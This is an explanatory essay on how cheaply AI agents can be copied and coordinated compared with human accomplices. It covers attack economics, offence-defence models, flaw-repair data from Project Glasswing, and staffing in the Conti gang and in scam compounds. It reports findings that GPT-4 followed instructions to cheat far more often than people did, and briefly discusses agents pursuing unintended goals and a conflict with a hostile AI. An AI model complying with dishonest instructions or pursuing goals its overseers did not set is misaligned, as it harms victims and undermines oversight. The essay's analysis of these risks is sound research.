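# How cheaply software agents can be copied and coordinated compared with people, and what this means for the reach of AI-enabled harm

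## What it takes to add a person and to add a software agent

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software and serve customers. Criminals use them too, and an agent run by a legitimate owner can cause damage by accident. Unlike an employer hiring another worker, whoever runs an agent can usually run a second for little more than the price of the computing. A person who wants to do harm on a large scale has usually needed other people, who must be found, trained, paid, directed and trusted. Researchers in economics and computer security have asked how much further harm can spread once that need weakens, and which limits remain.

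### Basic terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training. A computer loads the weights and then reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of a word. Providers usually charge by the token. Each running session of a model is a copy, or instance, and many copies can run at once from the same stored weights. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and tasks, and it may direct several copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing. It also lists delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent can do, so a person need not be the one who decides to add a copy.

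Most users reach the strongest models through a provider, who can inspect the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider has that control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

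A fixed cost is paid once, however many units follow. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, which here means one more worker, attempt or target. If *F* is the fixed cost and *c* the marginal cost, *n* workers cost *F* + *cn* in total, or *F*/*n* + *c* each. Recruitment and training recur for every new person, so they are part of *c*. For agents, nearly all the preparation is part of *F*. The developer has already paid to train the model, and the user pays once to build a harness and find instructions that work. After that, *c* is mostly the price of tokens.

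Coordination cost is the time, messages and errors involved in getting several workers to act together. If every member of a group must deal with every other, *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Hierarchies reduce that number but require managers and add delay. A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole operation because nobody can expand it as fast as the others. A correlated failure occurs when many copies fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, a setting or a fault.

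### One more person and one more copy

| | One more person | One more copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search, approach and vetting, with a risk of exposure each time | A command to the harness, if computing is available |
| Training | Days to years, again for each recruit | Nothing beyond what the model and harness already contain |
| Pay | Wages or a share of the proceeds | Tokens, or hardware and electricity |
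| Hours | Sleep, fatigue and other commitments set the limit | Continuous while money and computing last |
| Loyalty | Rests on pay, belief, fear or personal ties | No wage to bargain over, but possible refusal or pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Secrecy | May talk, leave or inform | Leaves records, which a provider may read |
| Passing on what one has learned | Teaching, slowly and with losses | Shared files, almost at once |
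| Variety of error | People tend to err in different ways | Copies tend to err alike |
| What can stop them | Arrest, illness, a change of heart | A closed account or a lack of computing; with an open-weight model, no provider can step in |

Much of this comparison predates working agents. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considered hypothetical minds that run on computers, including human minds transferred to software. A person needs close to two or even three decades before doing productive work, and raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average over 18 years. Copying a digital mind would be quick and would cost nothing beyond access to the hardware.

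This contrast overstates the software's advantage for an attacker, because a gang recruits people who are already grown, just as a user of AI runs a model that someone else has paid to train. The difference that matters is in supply, since the number of suitable and willing adults changes little from month to month, while the number of copies depends on hardware. Sotala stated this dependence on hardware explicitly and tried to estimate the number of copies. A digital mind as good at taking over other people's computers as the best malware operators might run 12,000 copies of itself, though this estimate rests on assumptions about future computers and the needs of such a mind that were largely guesswork.

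Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar list, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom argued that large human groups are inefficient because their members almost never share one purpose, and that a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. Copies could also pool their memories, so that each of a billion instances would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Current agents do this only partly. Their weights normally stay the same while they work, and one copy's discovery reaches the others when the harness saves it as text and passes it on. This is still far quicker than teaching a person, although every copy uses tokens to read the notes.

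Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed out that if identical AI systems control many robots and receive the same input, a single attack could make all the robots fail together. The same applies to an attacker's agents. A defence that stops one copy may well stop a thousand, while a thousand people would probably try a wider range of methods.

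### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it the agent. (Here "agent" has its older meaning of anyone who acts for another.) The people who do the work have aims of their own, and the principal cannot fully observe what they do. A hired worker may shirk, steal, leave or object. The problem is worse in large groups. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that each selfish member of a large group has reason to leave the effort to others, because one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Criminal principals also cannot take a dishonest associate to court, and the associate can go to the police.

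Moral reluctance is part of the same problem, and it can be measured. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a task in which others report die rolls on their behalf and higher reports earn more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to the language model GPT-4. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, the people complied in 42% of cases and the model in 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title. In a second game, about tax evasion, the rates were 26% and 61%.

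The gap widens when a scheme needs several participants. If five people decide independently and each has a 42% chance of complying, all five agree in about 1.3% of cases. For five independent decisions at 93%, the figure is about 70%. Copies of one model with the same instructions are not really independent, so they are more likely to all comply or all refuse. Real recruiters look for willing accomplices rather than picking people at random, and that search is part of the work of adding a person.

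These experiments involved small sums, small lies and models that are now old, so they do not establish how often a current model helps with a serious crime. Köbis and colleagues describe the safeguards of leading closed models against such requests as imperfect yet strong. In the experiments, compliance fell most when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, although it usually did not disappear. A provider can add such a ban to every request, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out.

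Delegation also affected the honesty of the people delegating. When people reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit and a machine did the reporting. However, people who wrote their instructions in plain language did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human. The vagueness of the dial, which let people avoid explicitly asking for a lie, therefore seems to matter more than the use of a machine.

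A copy thus removes several parts of the principal-agent problem, because it has no wage to negotiate, no prison sentence to fear and no way to trade information for leniency. Other parts remain. The developer is in effect a second principal, who has trained the model to refuse some tasks and may monitor its use. An agent may also misread an instruction or pursue a goal that nobody intended. Grace (2026), in the essay *AI*, argues that advanced AI brings a large supply of cheap mental work and, at the same time, many new actors whose values their makers do not know well. If Grace is right, the members of Bostrom's copy clan would agree with one another but not necessarily with the person who started them. Sotala's case for "perfect co-operation" was similarly limited to minds built without self-interest.

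### The argument and where it could fail

The reach of a harm consists of its speed, its breadth (how many targets it affects) and its coordination (how well its parts act together).

1. Some harms have stayed small, slow or rare because they took more labour than the people behind them could obtain.
2. Agents can do that labour.
3. Copies of an agent are cheap and start at once.
4. The reach of those harms therefore grows.

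Brundage and colleagues gave an early version of this argument for malicious use. They called an AI system efficient if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it complete the task many more times. Because of these properties and the ease with which software spreads, they expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and a wider range of targets. Their main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract money or information. Generic phishing reaches millions of people but rarely works. Messages that draw on the victim's own contacts and interests work better, but somebody has to do the research. Attackers have therefore had to trade scale against quality, and automating the research reduces that tradeoff.

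Labour was the scarce input in that example, but more workers add little when an attack depends on a restricted material, a physical presence or rare access. A harm may also be rare because people lack a motive to cause it, in which case cheap labour changes nothing until somebody wants to use it.

The claim that agents can do the work may hold for most steps of an operation and fail for a few. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, describes the effect of agents on computer intrusion as "attack compression", a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that one or more steps require. Koch adds that advanced intrusions still depend on access, context, tooling and the judgement of an operator. Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering that Sotala also uses, shows how much a few such steps can matter. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel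 on *n* processors, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With *f* = 0.9, ten processors make the job about 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because the last tenth of the work still takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to workers. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who replied that users with more processors tend to take on larger problems, in which the parallel part grows and the rest stays constant. This suggests that an attacker should find it easier to use copies to reach more targets than to speed up the attack on each one, because the copies must still wait for each victim to answer messages.

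Copies of an agent can start immediately only if computing capacity is available and the provider permits it. The price of a single run can also understate the cost of a success. If an attempt costs 2 dollars and succeeds once in a hundred times, each success costs 200 dollars on average, plus the cost of checking the results. That is low for some crimes but more than the target is worth in others.

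Even if agents can do the work cheaply, the reach of harm may not grow, because defenders can run copies too. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. Bengio and colleagues note that AI tools built for defence can shift this balance, sometimes unpredictably, since a program that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack. Brundage and colleagues' forecast applies only if adequate defences are absent. Attackers could also gain less from adding agents if copies that work together duplicate effort or pass on each other's mistakes.

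Accidents were never limited by a shortage of labour, but the low cost of copying agents can still increase their reach. A clerk who misunderstands a rule repeats the mistake only as fast as one person can work, and a colleague may notice. If the error is in a model or harness that the agents share, every copy can repeat it at the same time. Because copies are cheap, owners run many of them, with fewer people watching each one.

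Several kinds of evidence bear on these points. Economic models show what follows from assumed costs, but the costs themselves must come from other sources. The historical record indicates how much the need for recruits limited harmful groups before software agents existed, and data on prices and computing put bounds on how many copies anyone can run. Experiments measure how agents behave, alone and in groups, under known conditions that may differ from those outside the laboratory. Reports of real attacks come largely from companies that saw only part of the activity, and they omit whatever went undetected. Accident reports are the most direct evidence on correlated failure, but they depend on what the organisations involved choose to disclose.

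## Economic models of how cheap labour changes attack and defence

Security researchers have explained much of computer crime with a few short formulas, most of which predate working agents. The formulas show how much changes when one cost falls and the others stay the same, but not what an agent costs or how often it succeeds.

### When an attempt pays

An attacker who wants money has reason to make an attempt if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If *p* is the chance, *G* the gain and *c* the cost of one attempt, the condition is

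*pG* > *c*.

Suppose a deceptive message written for one particular person has an 8% chance of success and brings in $500 if it works. An attempt is then worth $40 on average. An attacker who pays someone $400 to research the victim and write the message loses an average of $360 per attempt. If an agent does the same work for $4, the attacker gains an average of $36, even though the victim is no easier to fool and the message is no better.

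*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) describes a gap of roughly this size. A person needs hours or days to research one victim, which costs hundreds of dollars, while a model might need minutes or hours at a tiny fraction of the price. These figures are a security researcher's rough judgement, not measurements.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014), a researcher at Microsoft, used the same condition to explain why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm. The attacker's costs include finding a suitable victim and turning access into money, and the gain is averaged over all attempts, including failures. There are also too few attackers to target everyone individually. Even if there had been two million at the time, there would have been a thousand internet users for each, so attackers who work on one victim after another never reach most people.

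Herley therefore separated attacks by how their costs grow. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people, an attack is scalable when *C*(2*N*) is much less than 2*C*(*N*), and non-scalable when *C*(*N*) grows in proportion to *N*. Spam and self-spreading viruses are scalable, while messages based on research into one person and attacks that require the attacker to be physically near each victim are non-scalable. Each additional victim of a scalable attack increases the gains but barely increases the costs. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley said in 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

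Many tricks that would work on one person are unprofitable on a large scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a dog's name. An attacker who knows it may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

An agent could do that kind of research cheaply, but the attack still would not be scalable in Herley's sense. Each additional victim would require more tokens, so the cost would still grow in proportion to the number of victims. But each victim would cost much less, so the attacker could afford to pursue less valuable ones.

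Until now, a target has had to be worth a lot to justify an attack. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value to be visible and, like wealth, concentrated among a few people, and does best to ignore nearly everyone else. A power law gives a rough idea of how many more targets become worthwhile as attacks get cheaper. Suppose that the number of targets worth more than *v* dollars is proportional to 1/*v*<sup>*a*</sup>, where a larger *a* means that valuable targets are rarer relative to modest ones. An attempt that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* is profitable on targets worth more than *c*/*p*. If *c* falls by a factor of 100 and *p* stays the same, the number of worthwhile targets rises by a factor of 100<sup>*a*</sup>, for example 100 if *a* = 1 or 10 if *a* = 0.5.

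The added victims are poorer than the earlier ones, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the money at stake. If *a* = 1 again and no target is worth more than $10 million, lowering the threshold from $100,000 to $1,000 multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by about 100 but only doubles their total value. Real values follow a power law over at most part of their range, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

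Power laws also weaken defences that make attacks take more work. *Economics, power laws, and hacking*, a post on John D. Cook's website, argues that if each password guess takes *r* times as much work, the number of accounts an attacker can break into falls by less than a factor of *r*. In the illustration with *a* = 0.5, attempts that take 100 times as much work would still leave a tenth of the targets worth attacking.

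Cheaper attempts also let attackers choose victims less carefully. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even, Herley calculates that the attacker needs a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Signs that good are rare. Even after decades of medical effort, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If the cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold, the attacker can break even with one success in 2,000, and by the same formula the sign need be only about five times as common among profitable victims.

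Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied this reasoning to large language models. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software flaw and building an exploit for it. Attackers face the same tradeoff between scale and quality as in phishing. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly left little-used software alone. Attackers have also treated their victims alike. For example, ransomware encrypts whatever files it finds and demands payment to restore them.

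Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron to see whether a model could tailor the second stage. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were genuine. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% genuine. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model's search $60 to $100, so in this collection the model was worth the extra cost only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Finding secrets that someone might pay to keep hidden required a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection, or tens of dollars per employee. The researchers considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025 but expected prices to keep falling. By then a small model was already more than 100 times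 cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding the passwords.

The researchers also gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and it reported flaws in 54. The model could not yet build and test working attacks, so the researchers checked each report by hand. They confirmed 19, three of them severe. The model dates from early 2025 and is well behind those of late 2026, so the result is better evidence that neglected software contains flaws that are easy to find than of how many an agent would find now.

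Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to an attacker, since an attack that fails 10% of the time because of them loses only 10% of its value. Herley's analysis suggests the opposite when profitable victims are rare, because the cost of false leads can then consume the entire gain. Which argument applies depends on the cost of checking. In the test on browser extensions, 35 of the 54 reports were false, and paying an expert to check them all would have been a noticeable expense for a criminal. An agent that can test its own findings for a few dollars removes most of that expense.

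Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost and so need only small success rates to stay profitable. In the running illustration, where each attempt costs $4 and a success gains $500, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.8%. That rate is low, but an agent that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would still lose money.

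Success rates and gains change when attempts become cheap. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) describes password theft as a tragedy of the commons. Anyone can take part, so the average return falls as more thieves arrive. A steady stream of fraudulent messages also makes users warier, and banks and browser makers add defences. If these reactions cut the success rate in the illustration from 8% to 0.8%, the $4 attempt would barely cover its cost. The number of attempts could therefore rise much more than the number of successes.

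An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than make money doesn't need to break even, but is limited by their budget. With the same 8% chance of success per attempt, a $10,000 budget yields two successes on average at $400 per attempt and 200 at $4.

### When one step stays expensive

The $4 attempt assumed that an agent does all the work. If a share *s* of the cost becomes free and the rest stays the same, total cost falls by a factor of

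1 / (1 − *s*),

which is 5 when *s* is 80% and 10 when *s* is 90%. This is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time. In the illustration, agents that take over 80% of the $400 attempt bring its cost down to $80, which is still twice the average return. At 90% the cost is $40 and the attempt breaks even. To get down to $4, agents must take over 99% of the original cost.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can buy as much of the remaining step as the operation needs at the old price. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) found that this was false for online bank fraud, where people were the scarce input.

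US rules limit a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Florêncio and Herley infer from this that a thief needs more than a password to take money permanently. If a password were enough, any customer could move their own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can afford their guarantees only because they can usually reverse such transfers. When thieves took $2 million from one business, for example, banks reversed $1.8 million.

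Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. Many mules believe they have taken a legitimate job. In one worked example, the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who in effect loses the $8,100 sent to the thief. If the mule cannot pay, the bank bears the loss.

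Most mules complete only one transfer, so each theft generally requires a new person. Passwords were far easier to obtain. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers for ten days saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using them all would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also cite an estimate by the network company Cisco that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

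*Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that a small reduction in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, agents that doubled the supply of passwords would have left the amount of fraud unchanged, while anything that doubled the supply of mules could have nearly doubled it.

Some of the evidence for this bottleneck is weaker than the logic. Florêncio and Herley point out that sellers offered stolen credentials for 5% of the account balance or less, and infer that emptying the account was the valuable part of the work. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale. In earlier work, they had also suggested that prices were low because sellers in these markets cheat so often that buyers will not pay much for anything. Both explanations could be true, so low prices alone do not show that mules were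 scarce. Florêncio and Herley also restrict their 2012 conclusions to the accounts of US consumers.

Criminals can also change the scheme to avoid the bottleneck. In a ransomware attack the victim pays the attacker, so nobody has to drain a bank account, and Carlini and colleagues give the relatively low cost of turning access into money as one reason ransomware is popular. Agents might also ease the bottleneck directly by recruiting money mules, since this consists largely of writing to strangers with a plausible offer of work, which a language model can do. But each mule must still be a real person with a real bank account, and banks watch for accounts that receive money and quickly pass it on.

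Herley observes more generally that an attacker who gains access to a computer still has to turn that access into money. The owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. People who break in to embarrass someone, or because they want the files themselves, have usually achieved their aim once they are inside. If breaking in costs the same in both cases, cheap agents should therefore add more to these harms than to theft for money.

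### When defenders add agents too

Both calculations hold the defender's spending fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides invest more. They start from a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success after investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*. They show that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed can depend on how much the two sides spend. Earlier writers had often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million overcomes $2 million. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall.

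Their main example for computers concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers do not. Suppose that the software contains *N* flaws, that each side searches independently, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The attacker can't use a flaw that both sides find, because the defender fixes it.

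Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds a share *x* of them. The attacker is left with 100*x*(1 − *x*) usable flaws, which is 9 when each side finds a tenth, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine-tenths. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new openings. Later the defender has found nearly everything, leaving little for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and derive a similar one for ground invasions, in which a larger army eventually lets the defender cover the whole front.

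The later phase occurs only if the defender can cover every route of attack and full coverage of a route is enough to block it. Missile defence probably does not meet both conditions. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability *Q*, then *A* missiles against *D* interceptors score an average of *QA*(1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup> hits. For example, if *P* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors score one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred score ten. Growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker at every scale, unless the defender can fill the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

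Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work. It seems more like the missile case than the software-flaw case, because a filter that stops a fixed share of fraudulent messages lets twice as many through when attackers send twice as many. A person who has seen through one fraudulent message may also believe the next, whereas a software flaw stays fixed once it is repaired.

The result for software depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders run the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. If equally funded sides find identical flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit. Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Defenders who find most flaws gain a lasting advantage only if they find them faster than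 programmers introduce them.

The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. If they fix only a share *f* of what they find, the number of usable flaws becomes 100*x*(1 − *fx*). The table gives the results for three illustrative values of *f*.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
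| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 87 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 96 |

The number of usable flaws can fall, and the later, defensive phase can begin, only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, however good both sides become at searching.

Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allow a rough comparison of the economic models with practice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is an update on an effort to secure important software before attackers can use comparable AI models against it. In about a month, the company and some 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that progress used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and repair them. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, reproduced the company's count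 for 22 May, which listed 1,596 flaws reported to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and 97 known repairs.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and found 202 flaws marked as fixed, in 113 projects. By November, its count was 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Reports had more than tripled since May, while repairs had slightly more than doubled. About 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

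Flaws also wait in a second queue before the maintainers hear of them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step. As with the password thieves, one step of the defenders' work has become very cheap, and the steps that still need people now determine the result.

The 4% figure probably understates how often flaws are repaired. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* explains that finders usually keep new flaws private for 90 days or until a repair is available. Many of the later reports were therefore still within the normal period. Some reports also describe no real flaw. VulnCheck found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, and five reported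 findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, yielded one confirmed vulnerability. In several other cases a repair seems to have predated Anthropic's report, possibly because someone else had found the same flaw, and that kind of overlap would help defenders.

Even if the true rate were ten times as high, it would still be below one half. The ledger covers only open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, so it is a poor guide to software in general. A company that pays engineers to maintain its own product may fix nearly everything it finds, while some programs have hardly anyone maintaining them. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the little-used browser extensions, one developer replied and fixed the extension, and the others did not answer. Cheap agents also increase the number of targets worth attacking most among programs like these.

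Slow repair also reduces the value of giving defenders the best models first. Suppose that with this head start, defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws and attackers find 10. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with one usable flaw on average. If defenders fix only 4% of what they find, attackers are left with between nine and ten, almost as many as if defenders had never searched.

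### Whether the balance changes at all

History gives some reason to doubt that agents will shift the balance between attack and defence much in either direction. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, notes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome costs about a million times less than it once did, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the conquered land and a hacker must protect their own systems, so a technology that favours attack or defence does not give either side a lasting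 advantage.

This explanation fits states better than lone attackers. Commenting on the essay, Wei Dai observed that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease is not also a defender. Ben Stewart gave the example of improvised explosives, which let a small group inflict large losses for little money. Another commenter, finm, suggested that if some step in defence takes a fixed amount of time, speeding up everything else helps the attacker. Human review and repair of software flaws seem to be such steps.

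Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, concerns a possible conflict between humanity and a hostile AI, though most of its objections apply more widely. He argues that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance because easy attack should make wars more frequent, while easy defence can make them longer, as in the First World War. He suggests that territory might be a better measure, and notes that four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held in the distant past. He adds that a flat trend over centuries does not rule out brief periods of advantage, which have often been long enough for one society to destroy another.

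O'Keefe adds that an AI would not need to defend itself against a weapon that harms only living things, so Tabarrok's explanation might not apply to it. He also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population do not appear in the data before 1600 but have occurred several times a century since. A commenter replied that modern wars involve more of the world at once and need not be worse for the countries fighting them. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the population, but those deaths were a very small share of the world's population.

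O'Keefe's point about brief advantages matters most for the reach of harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve ends in the defender's favour, but that doesn't help people who are attacked while it is still rising. Tabarrok's evidence from computing also has a gap when applied to agents, because processors became millions of times cheaper while the skilled people who could plan and carry out an intrusion stayed scarce. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders have relied on that scarcity for more than a decade. Past stability may have depended on a shortage of skilled labour, which agents now make cheap.

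Harm can also grow while the balance between attack and defence stays the same. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. By that measure, the balance has not shifted towards attackers. But if the share holds for the newest flaws, which attackers have had little time to use, attackers will have exploited more than twice as many flaws as in the year before.

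## The historical record of recruiting people for harm

Cheap labour can extend the reach of a harm only if a shortage of labour was limiting it. Most groups that set out to do harm leave no staff records, but leaks, court cases and the testimony of people who escaped show how a few large ones found their workers, what they paid them and what went wrong.

### What three large operations paid for labour

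In early 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked almost two years of internal chats from Conti, a ransomware gang. The journalist Brian Krebs read them and found that the gang worked much like a medium-sized company, with a human resources department, a budget for each unit and paydays on the 1st and 15th of the month (Krebs on Security, 2022). A manager known as Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

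Estimates of the gang's size differ. The security company Secureworks counted 81 people on the payroll at an average of $1,800 a month, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*. Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* describes the 62 people as one of five or six teams, which would put the total above 300.

On either headcount, Conti's wages were small compared with its revenue. Eighty-one people at $1,800 a month cost about $1.75 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated Conti's 2021 revenue at $180 million, which Synack considers too low because many victims never disclosed their payments. Wages were therefore about 1% of revenue, or less than 5% if there were six teams of 62 on the same pay. Not all the revenue was profit, since Conti also worked with outside partners, but free labour would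 have saved the gang very little.

Conti had more trouble finding and keeping workers than paying them. In May 2021 its leader, known as Stern, wanted 100 more people to work on the gang's malware. A manager known as Mango reported that the job advertisements drew comments about recruiting "galley slaves". Much of the work was monotonous. For example, workers tested the malware about every four hours against the latest update of Microsoft's antivirus program. Many low-level employees burned out or left, rival gangs approached senior members, and security breaches several times led managers to dismiss many people at once. Software agents are well suited to repetitive, round-the-clock work like the malware testing.

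More workers would not have solved all of Conti's problems. Employees repeatedly pleaded for money to pay overdue bills for servers and domain names, and the gang lost control of many infected computers because such bills went unpaid. By March 2022 Conti had attacked at least 700 large companies, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022). That is about eight for each of the 87 employees on Mango's list, but the chats don't show that doubling the staff would have doubled the number of victims.

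The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed people to pose as Americans on social media. The 2018 US indictment, reproduced in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*, alleges that the company had hundreds of employees, with more than 80 assigned to operations aimed at the United States by July 2016. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and managers gave them lists of US holidays. In September 2016 the company's monthly budget exceeded 73 million rubles ($1.25 million), which also covered operations aimed at Russia and other countries. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists and inventors* (2018) cites records of about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month, or about $2,000 per employee to cover wages and all other expenses.

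By 2016 many of the agency's social media groups had hundreds of thousands of followers, but the size of the audience doesn't show whether the groups changed what anyone did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* notes that the indictment does not allege that the operation altered the result of the election. The agency's workers built a large audience, but the operation's effect may have been limited more by how willing that audience was to change its mind.

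Workers in Southeast Asia's scam compounds contact strangers online, win their trust and steer them into fake investments, romances or gambling sites. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites credible estimates that the compounds have 300,000 or more workers from 66 countries. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's migration agency put the number at up to 300,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos alone, and estimated that traffickers had brought in people from more than 80 countries.

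The migration agency puts the number of trafficked people in the tens of thousands, while OHCHR believes that recruiters deceived most of the workers about the job or its conditions. OHCHR's account of life inside rests mainly on interviews with 19 survivors and statements from several dozen others. They described working days of 16 hours or more, pay deductions, and beatings for missed targets. One Thai worker had a target of $9,500 a day. None of the 19 received the full salary recruiters had promised.

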